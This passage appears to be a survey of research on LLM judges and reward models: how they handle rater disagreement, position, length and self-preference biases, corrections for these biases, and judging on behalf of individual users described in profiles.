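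To flag contested pairs, Zhang and colleagues compute |μ(A) − μ(B)| − λ(σ(A) + σ(B)), choosing the weight λ on a separate set of 500 examples. The value is low when the means (μ) are close together, the opinions are widely spread (high σ), or both. They measure success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen contested pair gets a lower value than a randomly chosen agreed pair, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

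| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Mean and variance, all labels | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |

In the Bradley-Terry models, a small gap between the two scores predicted disagreement slightly worse than guessing. Two larger reward models from other developers did no better. Predicting a variance improved detection without reducing accuracy, but an AUROC of 0.62 still means that the model ranks a contested pair and an agreed pair in the wrong order 38% of the time. A different design, which predicts how many raters will give an answer each score from 1 to 5, reached an AUROC of 0.65 on HelpSteer2, with 65.9% accuracy.

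Better detection of disagreement would still not show which answer a particular user prefers, because the variance measures only how much people disagree. If Ana and Ben swapped tastes, and equal numbers of people like each of them did the same, the pool of labels would keep the same mean and variance, and the model would still rank the same answer first for both of them. Flagging disagreement is useful as a reason to ask the user or to consult a judge that has information about the user.

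Zhang and colleagues use the flag to clean up benchmarks. They tested this on WildBench, where an LLM judge scores models' answers to real user requests. They ran their 1-to-5 model on answers from WildBench's five top-ranked models. For each answer, they multiplied the predicted chance of a score of 1 by the predicted chance of a score of 5, then ranked the prompts by the average result. Of the 50 most divisive prompts, 21 produced disagreement about whether to comply and eight were unclear. WildBench's judge preferred the complying answer in every case of disagreement about compliance. A model asked for clarification on six of the unclear prompts, and its reply lost on five of them.

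One proposal is for general benchmarks to drop prompts on which people disagree and compare models only on the rest. This would make the rankings fairer to models that refuse or ask questions. It would also remove many of the requests for which a personal answer matters most, so a model could score highly and still serve individual users badly.

### Twenty-five ratings for each answer

Four raters give only a coarse picture of disagreement. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is best known for its claim that different language models write much the same things, but it also includes a separate experiment on judges, with 25 ratings per item. The experiment used 50 open-ended requests from real users, such as one for a two-sentence advertisement for a car-cleaning service. For each request, 25 people rated each of 15 answers from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared the two answers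 in each of ten pairs, for a total of 31,250 ratings.

Jiang and colleagues compared the average human rating of each answer with scores from six reward models and two LLM judges. The judges were a November 2024 version of GPT-4o and Prometheus, a small open-weight model trained for grading, each used with two rubrics. The researchers also used 56 language models to compute perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a given model. Across all 750 answers, the average rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.31 for the judges, 0.33 for the reward models and 0.36 for perplexity. The highest correlation among the judges was 0.43, for GPT-4o with a rubric that covered only overall quality.

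Jiang and colleagues then repeated the comparison on answers with similar average ratings and on answers that divided the raters. GPT-4o's correlation fell from 0.43 to 0.28 on the 598 answers that remained after they removed those with unusually high or low ratings, and it was 0.16 on the 30 answers with the most disagreement. In the pairwise comparisons, the correlation fell from 0.24 on all 500 pairs to 0.05 on the 400 most disputed. They conclude that models are less well calibrated where people disagree or where answers are about equally good.

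Selecting answers in this way lowers a correlation even if the judge is just as good as before. A bathroom scale that is off by a kilogram or two will rank people well if they weigh between 50 and 100 kilograms, and badly if they all weigh between 70 and 72. Statisticians call this range restriction and have a standard formula for it. If r is the correlation in the full set, and the spread of human ratings in the subset is u times what it was, the expected correlation is

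r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

If the average ratings follow a bell curve and the filter applies to all answers together, removing the outliers cuts the spread to about 69% of the original. The formula then predicts that GPT-4o's correlation will fall from 0.43 to 0.31. The observed value was 0.28, so range restriction could explain about three quarters of the fall. This check is rough because the formula is meant for ordinary correlations, and these are rank correlations.

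Selecting disputed pairs narrows the range of average preferences almost by definition, because measured disagreement is highest when the votes divide evenly, and an even division puts the average preference close to zero. If 13 raters prefer one answer and 12 the other, a single changed vote reverses the result. The differences in average preference among such pairs are therefore mostly chance, which leaves little for a judge's scores to correlate with.

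In further checks that help separate the two explanations, Jiang and colleagues tried several ways of choosing the 40% of answers with the most similar ratings. When they chose from all requests at once, so that the whole subset had nearly the same rating, the judges' average correlation fell from 0.31 to about 0.1. When they chose within each request, which preserves the differences between requests, it fell only to between 0.21 and 0.24, and the reward models' average stayed between 0.28 and 0.33. Range restriction would produce this pattern. But the smaller fall does not prove that judges can rank close answers, because a judge can get a good correlation here just by recognizing which requests received better answers overall.

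The evidence on disagreement also depends on the measure used. On the 30 most disputed answers in Jiang and colleagues' study, the judges' average correlation fell to 0.07 by one measure but stayed at about 0.3 by another that corrects for chance agreement. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless describe their findings as consistent across methods. With only 30 answers, a correlation has a margin of error of roughly 0.35 in either direction, so neither figure is strong evidence.

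Even a perfect judge would fail this test, because if several answers really are equally good, their average ratings differ mostly by luck, and a judge that correctly scored them all the same would show no correlation. Jiang and colleagues worry that reward models give very different scores to answers that people like equally. Comparing the spread of the models' scores with the spread of the human averages would test this more directly. The finding least open to these objections is the low correlation on the full set, which suggests that judges' scores match even average human ratings only loosely on open-ended requests. Since the target was always an average, the experiment did not measure how well any judge predicts an individual's ratings.

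In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, a critique from September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues examine three claims about the text that models generate, but they do not examine this experiment. One claim was that metaphors about time from 25 models form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues shared with them, 90% used the river and 3% used weaving. Many rarer images also appeared.

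The second dispute is over how similar two answers must be to count as evidence of sameness. Jiang and colleagues set the threshold at a similarity score of 0.8, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas exceeded it. The original pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains. The third dispute is over the claim that a remedy has to come from training, but Schaeffer and colleagues showed that rewording the prompt raises measured diversity. These disputes don't involve the human ratings or the judges' scores.

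### Which people make up the majority

The studies so far treat a dataset's raters as one population. In MultiPref, however, each pair was rated by two ordinary crowd workers and two experts screened by the dataset's makers. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examines whether the choice between these groups changes the consensus.

On 2,885 pairs, the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. Even on these relatively easy pairs, the two groups gave different labels 23.6% of the time and chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time (about 265 pairs). MultiPref has roughly 4,000 contested pairs, so cases where each group agreed internally but opposed the other can explain only a small part of the disagreement that Zhang and colleagues studied. Most of it is within the groups. The two experts gave different labels on half of all pairs, so assuming a single expert view is nearly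 as doubtful as assuming a single human view.

Jha found that crowd and expert labels produced the same ranking of the six models in MultiPref. This was partly luck, because switching raters typically moved a model's win rate by about two percentage points, and two neighboring models were less than one point apart. Jha estimates that switching raters would alter a ranking of six models 28% of the time and a ranking of ten models 86% of the time.

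This averaging does not protect individual verdicts. If 60% of crowd workers prefer the short necklace answer and 60% of experts prefer the long one, the consensus label depends on which group the developer hired, and so does the best verdict for a judge that has no information about the user.

Jha tested which group LLM judges follow, using three open-weight models on 2,500 MultiPref pairs. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the table covers only the pairs on which that judge gave the same verdict both times.

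| Judge | Matches expert majority | Matches crowd majority | Lean to the crowd (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points (3.4 to 10.3) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points (2.2 to 8.2) |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points (0.8 to 6.7) |

All three judges agree more with crowd workers than with experts, so a developer who checked the first judge against crowd workers would report agreement almost seven points higher than one who checked it against experts. These differences are less certain than the table suggests. When Jha included the pairs on which a judge had changed its verdict, they shrank to 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and for two of the three judges the margin of error included zero. An earlier run of Qwen3.6-27B on half as many pairs was also inconclusive. Still, every estimate shows more agreement with the crowd, and Gemma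 comes from a different developer than the two Qwen models.

The lean was largest for the judge that most often changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed, and smallest for the judge that did so least. Jha had first attributed the lean to noisier expert labels, which would lower any judge's agreement with them. Jha withdrew this explanation because, if it were right, the most consistent judge should have had the largest lean. The evidence is weak because there were only three judges, and two unrelated rankings of three items match one time in six.

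Finally, Jha suggests that developers mostly train open-weight models on preferences from paid crowd workers, so a judge built on such a model may already favor what the crowd prefers before it judges any comparisons. Jha could not test this because the origin of the three models' training data is unknown. A direct test would be to train two copies of the same model, one on crowd labels and one on expert labels, and check whether each favors the preferences of the group that labeled its data.

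## Position, length and other biases when two answers are close

The judges in Jha's experiment sometimes changed their verdict when the same two answers appeared in the opposite order. Those verdicts must have depended partly on position or chance. Position bias is a tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. It seldom matters when the judge strongly prefers one answer, but it can decide the verdict when the judge's preference is weak.

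### How a bias settles a close comparison

Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, measure position bias by running each comparison in both orders. They treat a verdict as a margin in favor of whichever answer appears first. If q is the judge's preference for answer A over answer B, and b is the pull of the first slot, the two margins are

A shown first: q + b

B shown first: −q + b

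The judge's preference between the answers changes sign when they swap places, but its position bias stays the same. Half the sum of the two margins is therefore the position bias, b, and half their difference is the preference, q.

| Preference q | Pull b | Margin, A first | Margin, B first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | The first slot wins both times |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | −1 | Answer A wins both times |

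Position decides the verdict whenever b is larger than q in absolute value. Testing only one order can't reveal this, because a margin of 1.5 could also come from a preference of 1.5 and no bias. In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove the same point for judges whose verdicts are partly random. They also simulated 1,000 comparisons by two judges, one unbiased and one with a strong pull toward the first slot. Their method estimated the pulls at 0.01 and 1.40 when it used both orders, but with a single order the estimate stayed far from the true value.

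Questions of personal preference often fall in the first row of the table because q in these formulas is the judge's preference, not the user's. If a user-blind judge finds both necklace answers correct and clear, q may be only 0.5, even though Ben strongly prefers the short one. The order of the answers then determines which one the judge picks.

Such errors can leave a benchmark's rankings almost unchanged. *AudioJudge* (2025) examined how models judge pairs of spoken replies that people had rated as ties, and every model tended to prefer the longer reply. Yet GPT-4o-Audio's ranking of the competing systems correlated above 0.9 with the human ranking, because ties made up only about a fifth of the data and the bias did not favor any particular system. A developer who looked only at the ranking would not have noticed the bias on close pairs.

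### How strong position bias is

Gondara and colleagues gave each of three judges 500 pairs of answers in both orders. The judges scored each pair from +2, a strong preference for the first answer, to −2, a strong preference for the second. The average position bias was −0.33 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B, which favored the second answer, and +0.89 for Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, which favored the first. Because even the direction of the bias varies between judges, a developer can't correct for it without measuring it in the judge they use.

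Each judge also compared an answer with itself on 4,000 prompts. DeepSeek called a tie 95.8% of the time and Qwen 99.6%, but Nemotron only 42.3%. DeepSeek and Qwen showed almost no position bias on identical texts, although they showed a clear one on different answers. A judge can presumably recognize identical texts and call a tie, so this test may miss a bias that appears when two answers differ even slightly.

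Position bias had a large effect when the judges chose the best of several answers. Gondara and colleagues had them compare every pair of candidates once, always showing the earlier-listed candidate first. With four candidates, a judge without position bias should pick each place in the list about 25% of the time. Nemotron picked the first-listed answer in 67.5% of cases, and DeepSeek picked the last-listed in 44.6%.

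*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve judges, all released in 2025 or earlier, on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. One annotator compared each pair on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and could call a tie on any criterion. The table shows how swapping the order of the two answers affected the judges' verdicts.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | First slot won both times | Second slot won both times |
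|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.4% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5 | 83.2% | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.0% | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.0% | 22.1% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.1% | 45.7% | 3.5% |
| Average of all twelve | 64.8% | 15.0% | 4.2% |

In the remaining cases the judge called a tie in one order only. The strongest judges changed far fewer verdicts than average, but still about one in eight. DeepSeek-V3 favored the two slots almost equally often and still changed 22% of its verdicts, so a judge with almost no average bias can still give unstable individual verdicts.

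Some of this instability is chance, since a model can give different replies to the same prompt. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two good answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a question disagreed with the majority, and on 28% of questions more than 20% did. The judges often named a winner between answers they scored almost equally. When they scored the answers separately on a ten-point scale, the average gap was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other.

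GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict favored answer A on 72% of the questions, which Yagubyan attributes to a bias toward the answer shown first. The order was random in each trial, which makes the figure hard to interpret. If "A" meant whichever answer came first, a judge that consistently preferred one answer would have appeared to change its mind half the time. If "A" meant a particular answer regardless of position, the 72% could reflect a preference for the model that wrote it. The figure is also imprecise because there were only 29 questions.

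### Why swapping the order leaves length bias in place

Length bias is a tendency to favor longer answers regardless of what the user wants. Unlike a slot, length travels with the answer. Suppose the judge's preference q is the sum of s, its preference on everything except length, and ℓ, the pull of the longer answer's length. The margins for the necklace pair are then

Long answer first: (s + ℓ) + b

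Short answer first: −(s + ℓ) + b

Half the difference between the two margins is s + ℓ. This removes the position bias, but the length bias remains and counts as part of the judge's preference. If the answers are otherwise equal (s = 0), with ℓ = 2 and b = 1, the margins are 3 and −1, as in the second row of the first table. The judge picks the longer answer both times and passes the swap test, even though length is the only reason for its preference.

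A judge biased toward longer answers gives the wrong verdict for Ben, who wants brevity, and the right one for Ana, who wants detail. A developer who checked the judge against users like Ana would mistake the bias for skill. Getting the same verdict with the answers in either order doesn't show whether the judge understands what Ana wants or always favors length.

One way to isolate length bias is to use questions where taste should not matter. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school math problems, each with a short correct answer, a long correct answer and a wrong one. An unbiased model should choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether the correct one is short or long. A model may still consider length, as long as length alone does not lead it to prefer a wrong answer.

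*Judging the Judges* (2026) used 50 pairs of answers in which the longer one elaborated on the shorter one without adding facts. Three judges, listed as Pro, Flash and Llama, favored the longer answer, with scores of +0.40, +0.24 and +0.44, where zero means no preference. They also preferred a complete answer to a cut-off one in 88% to 100% of cases, so they could recognize completeness even though they rewarded padding. But favoring the longer answer is a bias only if the user doesn't want the elaboration, and Ana might want it even if it contains no new facts.

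### How strong length bias is

Longer answers are often better, so how often a judge chooses them means little without human verdicts on the same pairs. In PRIMEAPE, judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons and annotators in 60.2%. Ten of the twelve judges chose it more often than annotators did. On overall quality, the gap between judges and annotators was close to zero when the two lengths were within 25% of each other, but rose to 9.1 percentage points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other. The long necklace answer is almost seven times as long as the short one. Mikhailov and colleagues point out that length and content vary together in the PRIMEAPE pairs, so the 9.1 points may not all come from length.

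The human figure is also an average. If a judge chose the longer answer as often as the annotators did, it would show no length bias by this measure, but it would still choose the longer answer far more often than Ben does.

Other studies also found that judges tend to prefer longer answers. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of human preferences between long-form answers, GPT-4o picked the longer answer where people had picked the shorter one 248 times, and made the opposite error 171 times, or in about two in five of these disagreements. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), doubling the length of a medical answer was associated with a gain of 1.31 places in the judges' rankings, after adjustment for the answer's position and the model that wrote it. On a second dataset, of conversations with two to eight turns, the gain ranged from 1.66 to 3.00 places. Longer medical answers may contain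 more useful information, so some of this gain may not be bias.

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, found much weaker effects. They used GPT-5.2 to rank five models' answers to 3,000 questions, five times per question and in random order. The longer answer ranked higher in 53.7% of 149,290 pairs. Depending on its position, an answer was ranked first between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if position had no effect. GPT-5.2 is newer than the judges in PRIMEAPE, and it judged each answer by a written principle, which may have limited any general preference for longer answers. The five models it ranked were also versions of the same Llama model, so their answers may have differed less in length.

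Even a weak effect can matter when the competitors are close. One Llama version beat another 52% to 48%, a smaller advantage than longer answers had over shorter ones (53.7%). Length could explain this narrow win only if it differed systematically between the two versions, and Sana and colleagues conclude that it does not explain their main ranking. They had no human verdicts on the same answers, so they can't tell how much of the advantage of longer answers is bias.

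### Self-preference

A judge may also favor its own answers or those of related models. Mikhailov and colleagues measured this self-preference by comparing a judge's verdicts with those of annotators and unrelated judges. Nine of twelve combinations of a judge and a related model showed self-preference, with an advantage of 5.2 to 11.0 percentage points. The largest was GPT-5's preference for answers from a 2023 version of GPT-4. But judges did not always favor their own answers or those of related models. GPT-4o-mini favored its own answers by 10.0 points but disfavored GPT-4's by 7.0, and Llama-3.3-70B slightly disfavored its own.

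Self-preference was stronger for overall quality (5.7 points) and naturalness (5.3) than for safety (1.7), so it was strongest where verdicts depend most on taste. Judges may partly be favoring a familiar style. Swapping the order of the answers doesn't remove that bias, because style, like length, is part of the answer itself. The bias benefits users who happen to like the style but gives those who dislike it the wrong verdict more often. Self-preference and length bias can also interact, though not in a consistent direction. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found less self-preference on longer answers in one medical dataset and more in the other.

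### Corrections for position

The simplest correction is to show each pair in a random order. In the example with q = 0.5 and b = 1, the first slot always wins, so answers A and B each win half the time. Over many questions, neither model gains from its position, which makes a ranking fairer. But the verdict on any one close pair becomes random, and a small preference for A disappears.

Running the same comparison many times reduces chance variation. In Yagubyan's data, the majority verdict from 11 trials matched the majority verdict from 50 trials 95% of the time on average. But if every trial presents the answers in the same order, repetition only makes the position bias more consistent.

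Another common correction is to run both orders and call a tie unless both verdicts pick the same answer. This correctly keeps the verdict when q = 2. When q = 0.5, it avoids a false winner but also discards the judge's weak preference. If the judge gives margins or probabilities, a developer can recover that preference by estimating b and removing it.

Averaging the probabilities from the two orders gives a different answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model with q = 0.5 and b = 1, the judge picks A 82% of the time when A comes first and 38% when it comes second, for an average of 60%. Without the bias, it would pick A 62% of the time. Raising b to 3 lowers the average to 52%, although the judge's preference is unchanged.

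These methods remove the influence of position with varying success. The best of them recovers the answer that a judge given no information about the user would have preferred without position bias, and that answer is the same for Ana and Ben.

A tie can also hide a personal preference. Zhang, Meng and colleagues prove that when raters must choose A or B, their choices cannot show how many would have called a tie. If 60% choose the long answer, perhaps nobody sees the two as equal, or perhaps half do and the other half split 60 to 40. Letting human raters call ties distinguishes these cases. But when a model judge calls a tie because its two verdicts conflict, the tie reflects the judge's uncertainty, and Ana and Ben may both have firm preferences.

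### Corrections for length

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, correct reward models without retraining them. A scalar reward model first turns a question and answer into a list of numbers, h, and then multiplies these by a list of weights, w, to get a score. The method finds a direction C in which the numbers tend to vary with length, using natural differences between answers as well as versions rewritten to be longer or shorter. It then replaces the weights with

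w′ = w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C

At λ = 0 nothing changes, and at λ = 1 the weights no longer respond to that direction. Liu, Miao and colleagues choose the λ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on ordinary preference data by more than a fixed amount. They prepare similar edits for features such as formatting and confidence. For a new dataset, they select the edits that seem most relevant without looking at which answers people preferred.

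Five reward models agreed with Chatbot Arena voters who had preferred the shorter or plainer answer only 32.8% of the time on average, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Selecting these votes exaggerates the problem, since any judge that leans toward longer answers will do badly on them. A correction that removed much of the models' lean toward long or heavily formatted answers raised average accuracy to 50.8%, about the level of guessing, though individual models ranged from 39.7% to 69.6%. The correction did not teach the models when a voter would want a short answer.

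The correction also reduced how much longer answers became when the reward model was used to train another model. Training the small model Qwen3-4B with the uncorrected reward model raised its average answer length from 274 words to 331, while training with the corrected one raised it to 285. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the answers from the corrected training slightly higher, at 4.53 out of 10 against 4.29. These ratings come from another model judge and do not show whether users who want detail were equally satisfied.

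There is evidence that length correction can hurt people who prefer longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work on two correction methods, one that balanced the training data and one that scored length separately. Both reduced the link between length and reward, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favored the longer answer. A uniform correction can therefore reduce errors for Ben while increasing them for Ana. In the necklace example, setting ℓ to zero leaves a tie for both, and reversing its sign gives the right answer for Ben and the wrong one for Ana.

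### Calibration on human labels

A developer can also use human labels to correct the differences that remain after removing position bias. For *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) collected over 410,000 verdicts from 21 LLM judges, showing every pair in both orders. Their method fits a score for each competing model and a separate order effect for each judge. It then finds the ranking that the judges' scores share and adjusts it using a smaller set of human comparisons.

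This saves a lot of human labeling. On Chatbot Arena, with 20 competing models, the usual method of fitting scores to human votes alone needed at least 800 comparisons to give finite scores in every test. DIAL needed far fewer to produce rankings close to those of held-out human voters. It also stayed accurate when the researchers showed 95% of pairs in only one order, while methods that ignored order became much less accurate.

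However, DIAL fits one set of human scores to everyone's votes. Its simplest form fixes the judges' shared ranking in advance and uses the human labels only to set a single multiplier, so replacing the pooled votes with Ben's could only strengthen, weaken or reverse that ranking. A more flexible version lets human votes reshape the ranking, but it would need enough votes from Ben. Both versions rank models, so neither would show which answer Ben wants to a particular question. Cai and colleagues leave differences between people's preferences to future work.

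BayesJudge shows more clearly how calibration can affect individual raters. Zhang, Meng and colleagues predicted how three experts and five crowd workers would judge pairs of text summaries. For each rater, they used the other people's verdicts and that rater's own earlier labels, with or without GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on the summaries in both orders.

| Evidence used | Accuracy for experts | Accuracy for crowd workers |
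|---|---|---|
| Human verdicts only | 43.7% | 68.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini only | 59.5% | 39.2% |
| Both | 65.3% | 42.3% |

Adding the judge improved predictions for the experts but made them much worse for the crowd workers, even though the method corrected for position bias and modeled each rater's labeling habits. On chat answers, Jha's judges agreed more with the crowd than with the experts. In both cases, the preference that remained after correcting for position suited some people better than others.

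### Users who prefer short answers

The most direct test would measure the same judge's length bias separately for users who want short answers and users who want long ones. No published study seems to have done this with real users. Liu, Miao and colleagues grouped votes by the answer each person chose on one occasion, but someone who chose a short answer once may usually want detail.

Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) come closer in *EVALUESTEER*, which uses invented users who want either verbose or concise answers. They found judges with no information about the user leaned toward verbose answers. But their headline accuracies average over both kinds of user, which can hide a strong lean.

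People differ in how much they value length. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analyzed ratings that 1,396 people gave to 29,347 answers in late 2023. They estimated how strongly each person's ratings rose or fell with length among answers to the same prompt. The weight a person gave to length was fairly stable across conversations. People who asked for shorter answers in written feedback gave length less weight, even when they had asked in an earlier conversation, and people who asked for longer answers gave it more.

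A developer could therefore, in principle, choose a different length correction for each user, for example by changing λ in BiasReducer's formula, but the right value is hard to estimate. Participants had a median of six conversations, too few to measure most people's weights well. The best use of personal information improved predictions of their choices by only 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from a better model of everyone's preferences combined. An explicit request for short answers may be a more practical starting point than a few ratings.

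## Judging from a description of the user

The simplest way to tell a judge about a user is to describe the user in the prompt. Dong and colleagues gave models a user profile, a question and two answers, and asked which answer that user would most likely prefer. The method requires no training, and a developer can use the same model to judge for someone else by changing the profile.

Profiles draw on four main kinds of information. Demographics, such as age, job or religion, are easy to collect, but they describe groups whose members may disagree about lists as much as everyone else does. A self-description is about Ben himself, but "I value honesty" doesn't help the judge choose between two honest answers. Stated criteria can settle a comparison if they address the way the answers differ, as "no more than three sentences" would on the necklace question. Past choices show which answers Ben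 picked, but the judge has to work out why. If he once picked a short answer over a long one, he may have liked its length or its tone, or noticed an error in the other.

### The first test of personalized judges

Dong and colleagues tested four models in 2024. The table shows the accuracy of the model that did best on average. They call it GPT-4 and list it in the appendix as the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Guessing would score 50%.

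| Dataset | What the judge had to guess | With profile | Without profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Reddit | Which of two comments the person wrote | 94.6% | not tested |
| PRISM | Which of two chatbot answers the person rated higher | 72.8% | 68.5% |
| OpinionQA | Which of two survey answers the person gave | 63.5% | 57.5% |
| Empathetic Conversations | Which of two essays about a news story the person wrote | 59.1% | 49.8% |

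The last column comes from an appendix table whose caption names a different model, Command R+, but its figures with a profile match GPT-4's.

The comments in Personal Reddit contain clues to facts in the profile. For example, someone who remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school must have been a child around 1990. Dong and colleagues compare the task to checking whether one text follows from another. The high score therefore has little to do with taste, but does show that a judge can use relevant information when the profile contains it.

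PRISM is the only dataset in which the judge chose between chatbot answers on someone's behalf. In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries rated answers to their own questions, so the labels come from the people whose preferences the judge has to predict. GPT-4 was right 68.5% of the time without a profile, and this gain over guessing was about four fifths of its gain with one. Dong and colleagues removed refusals and pairs of answers that the person rated within ten points of each other on a 100-point scale, which probably made the task easier.

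### Persona sparsity

Dong and colleagues blame the low scores mainly on profiles that lack information relevant to the question, a problem they call persona sparsity. A judge can infer almost nothing about which drinks a person likes, for instance, from the fact that the person is a doctor. The profiles for PRISM contained nine demographic facts and nothing about how the person wanted a chatbot to answer.

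To see how much these facts helped, Dong and colleagues removed most of them. On OpinionQA, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 63% with the full profile to 61% with three facts and 59% with religion alone. On PRISM, it was 73% with all nine facts, 71% with three and 73% with religion alone. Demographics helped to predict opinions on public questions, but the eight facts besides religion did not improve predictions of which chatbot answer a user would choose. Religion seems unlikely to explain the four-point gain over no profile on PRISM. Some of the gain may be chance, since with about 1,000 pairs each figure has a margin of error of nearly three points. Some may also come from prompting the judge to consider a particular user.

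The crowd workers who guessed OpinionQA answers from profiles did about as well as GPT-4, which also suggests that the profiles lack necessary information. If people and a model do equally badly with the same profile, a more capable judge may not do much better. But the crowd workers' score is not an upper limit. Individual workers were right only 59.6% of the time, and two workers agreed on about 60% of items.

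Simple statistical methods can predict people's answers from demographics better than language models do. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared four LLMs with conventional predictors on the General Social Survey, an American opinion survey. A lookup by demographic group predicted individual answers with 58.9% accuracy, and none of the LLMs beat it. Logistic regression reached 62.2%. On the World Values Survey, which covers many countries, the LLMs trailed the lookup by 14 to 22 points when asked for a single answer. A predictor fitted to other respondents' answers has an advantage over a prompted model, but the gap shows that the models also made poor use of the information they had.

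Sometimes a description of a user contains the relevant information only indirectly. *VIBE-Bench* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where the profile and the preference to be inferred from it concern different subjects. For example, a user's conversations about work or sport may reveal a personality trait, which may suggest what kind of emotional support would help. In its tests, personalized models mostly relied on surface similarity between texts and failed to learn such links reliably. The users were invented and the right answers came from psychological theory, so the benchmark tests whether a model can make the inference but not whether a real person would agree with it.

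### Certainty and abstention

If a profile says nothing relevant, the judge should ideally recognize this and abstain. Dong and colleagues asked each judge to rate its certainty from 1 to 100, reserving scores above 80 for direct and explicit evidence in the profile. They then separated the verdicts using a threshold of 80. The results for GPT-4 were:

| Dataset | Verdicts with high certainty | Accuracy on these | Accuracy on the rest |
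|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Reddit | 243 of 523 | 94% | 95% |
| PRISM | 120 of 991 | 90% | 70% |
| OpinionQA | 480 of 3,015 | 80% | 60% |
| Empathetic Conversations | 4 of 506 | 100% | 59% |

Verdicts given with high certainty were more accurate on PRISM and OpinionQA, but they covered only 12% of cases on PRISM and 16% on OpinionQA. A developer who needs a verdict on every pair still needs another method for the rest.

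The PRISM result also depends less on the user's profile than it appears to. When GPT-4 was given only the user's religion, it still gave 92 high-certainty verdicts, and 88% of them were correct. Dong and colleagues explain that one answer was often clearly better regardless of who was asking. A benchmark that kept only these verdicts would mostly compare models on questions where users agree. On OpinionQA, by contrast, the number of high-certainty verdicts fell from 480 to 10 when GPT-4 was given only the respondent's religion, so its certainty there did depend on the profile.

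The certainty threshold doesn't carry over from one model to another. On OpinionQA, GPT-3.5 rated 97% of its verdicts as high certainty and was right on 57% of them, while Command R+ rated two of its 3,015 verdicts that way. A developer would need first-person labels to find a threshold that works for a particular judge.

Letting the judges call a tie was less useful, because they seldom did so. On Empathetic Conversations, where about a fifth of the cases were ties, GPT-4's accuracy fell to 41.7%. A tie is also a poor way to express uncertainty about users who, like Ana and Ben, have clear preferences.

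### Which information helps most

An appendix to *P-GenRM* compares several kinds of user information by giving each to the same judge, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's o3. The test used 15% of the PRISM data and averaged five runs.

| Information added to the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 62.4% |
| Self-description | 63.2% |
| Demographics | 63.3% |
| Criteria weighted by the user, such as factuality 98 and creativity 9 | 63.6% |
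| A persona that o3 first inferred for the user | 64.0% |
| Style requirements in the user's own words | 64.2% |
| Persona, style requirements and weighted criteria together | 66.2% |

Every kind of information helped a little, and combining them added 3.8 points. The scores for single inputs differ by at most one point, and the table gives no margins of error, so their order may be due to chance. With the richest profile, o3 still misjudged about one pair in three.

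Weighted criteria may help so little because people rate the criteria similarly. In PRISM, participants rated the importance of several qualities from 0 to 100. Chen, Zheng and Zhu report averages of 90 for helpfulness and 89 for factuality, so a high rating for either hardly distinguishes one user from another. When they added these ratings to a statistical model that predicted people's choices with 65.8% accuracy, its accuracy did not detectably improve. Adding demographics and experience with chatbots lowered accuracy by 0.55 points.

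The ratings did contain some information, since people who gave a quality high priority tended to prefer models that other participants considered strong on it. But the ratings did not reliably predict how much weight people gave to the textual features meant to represent those qualities. Ana and Ben might both ask for "helpful" answers, when Ana means a full list and Ben means two sentences. An LLM judge can interpret such words more flexibly than a statistical model, but it still has to guess what the user means.

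Outdated profiles are probably not the main problem. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu et al., 2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years and showed them what they had written about how an AI should behave. Of these, 92% agreed it still reflected their preferences.

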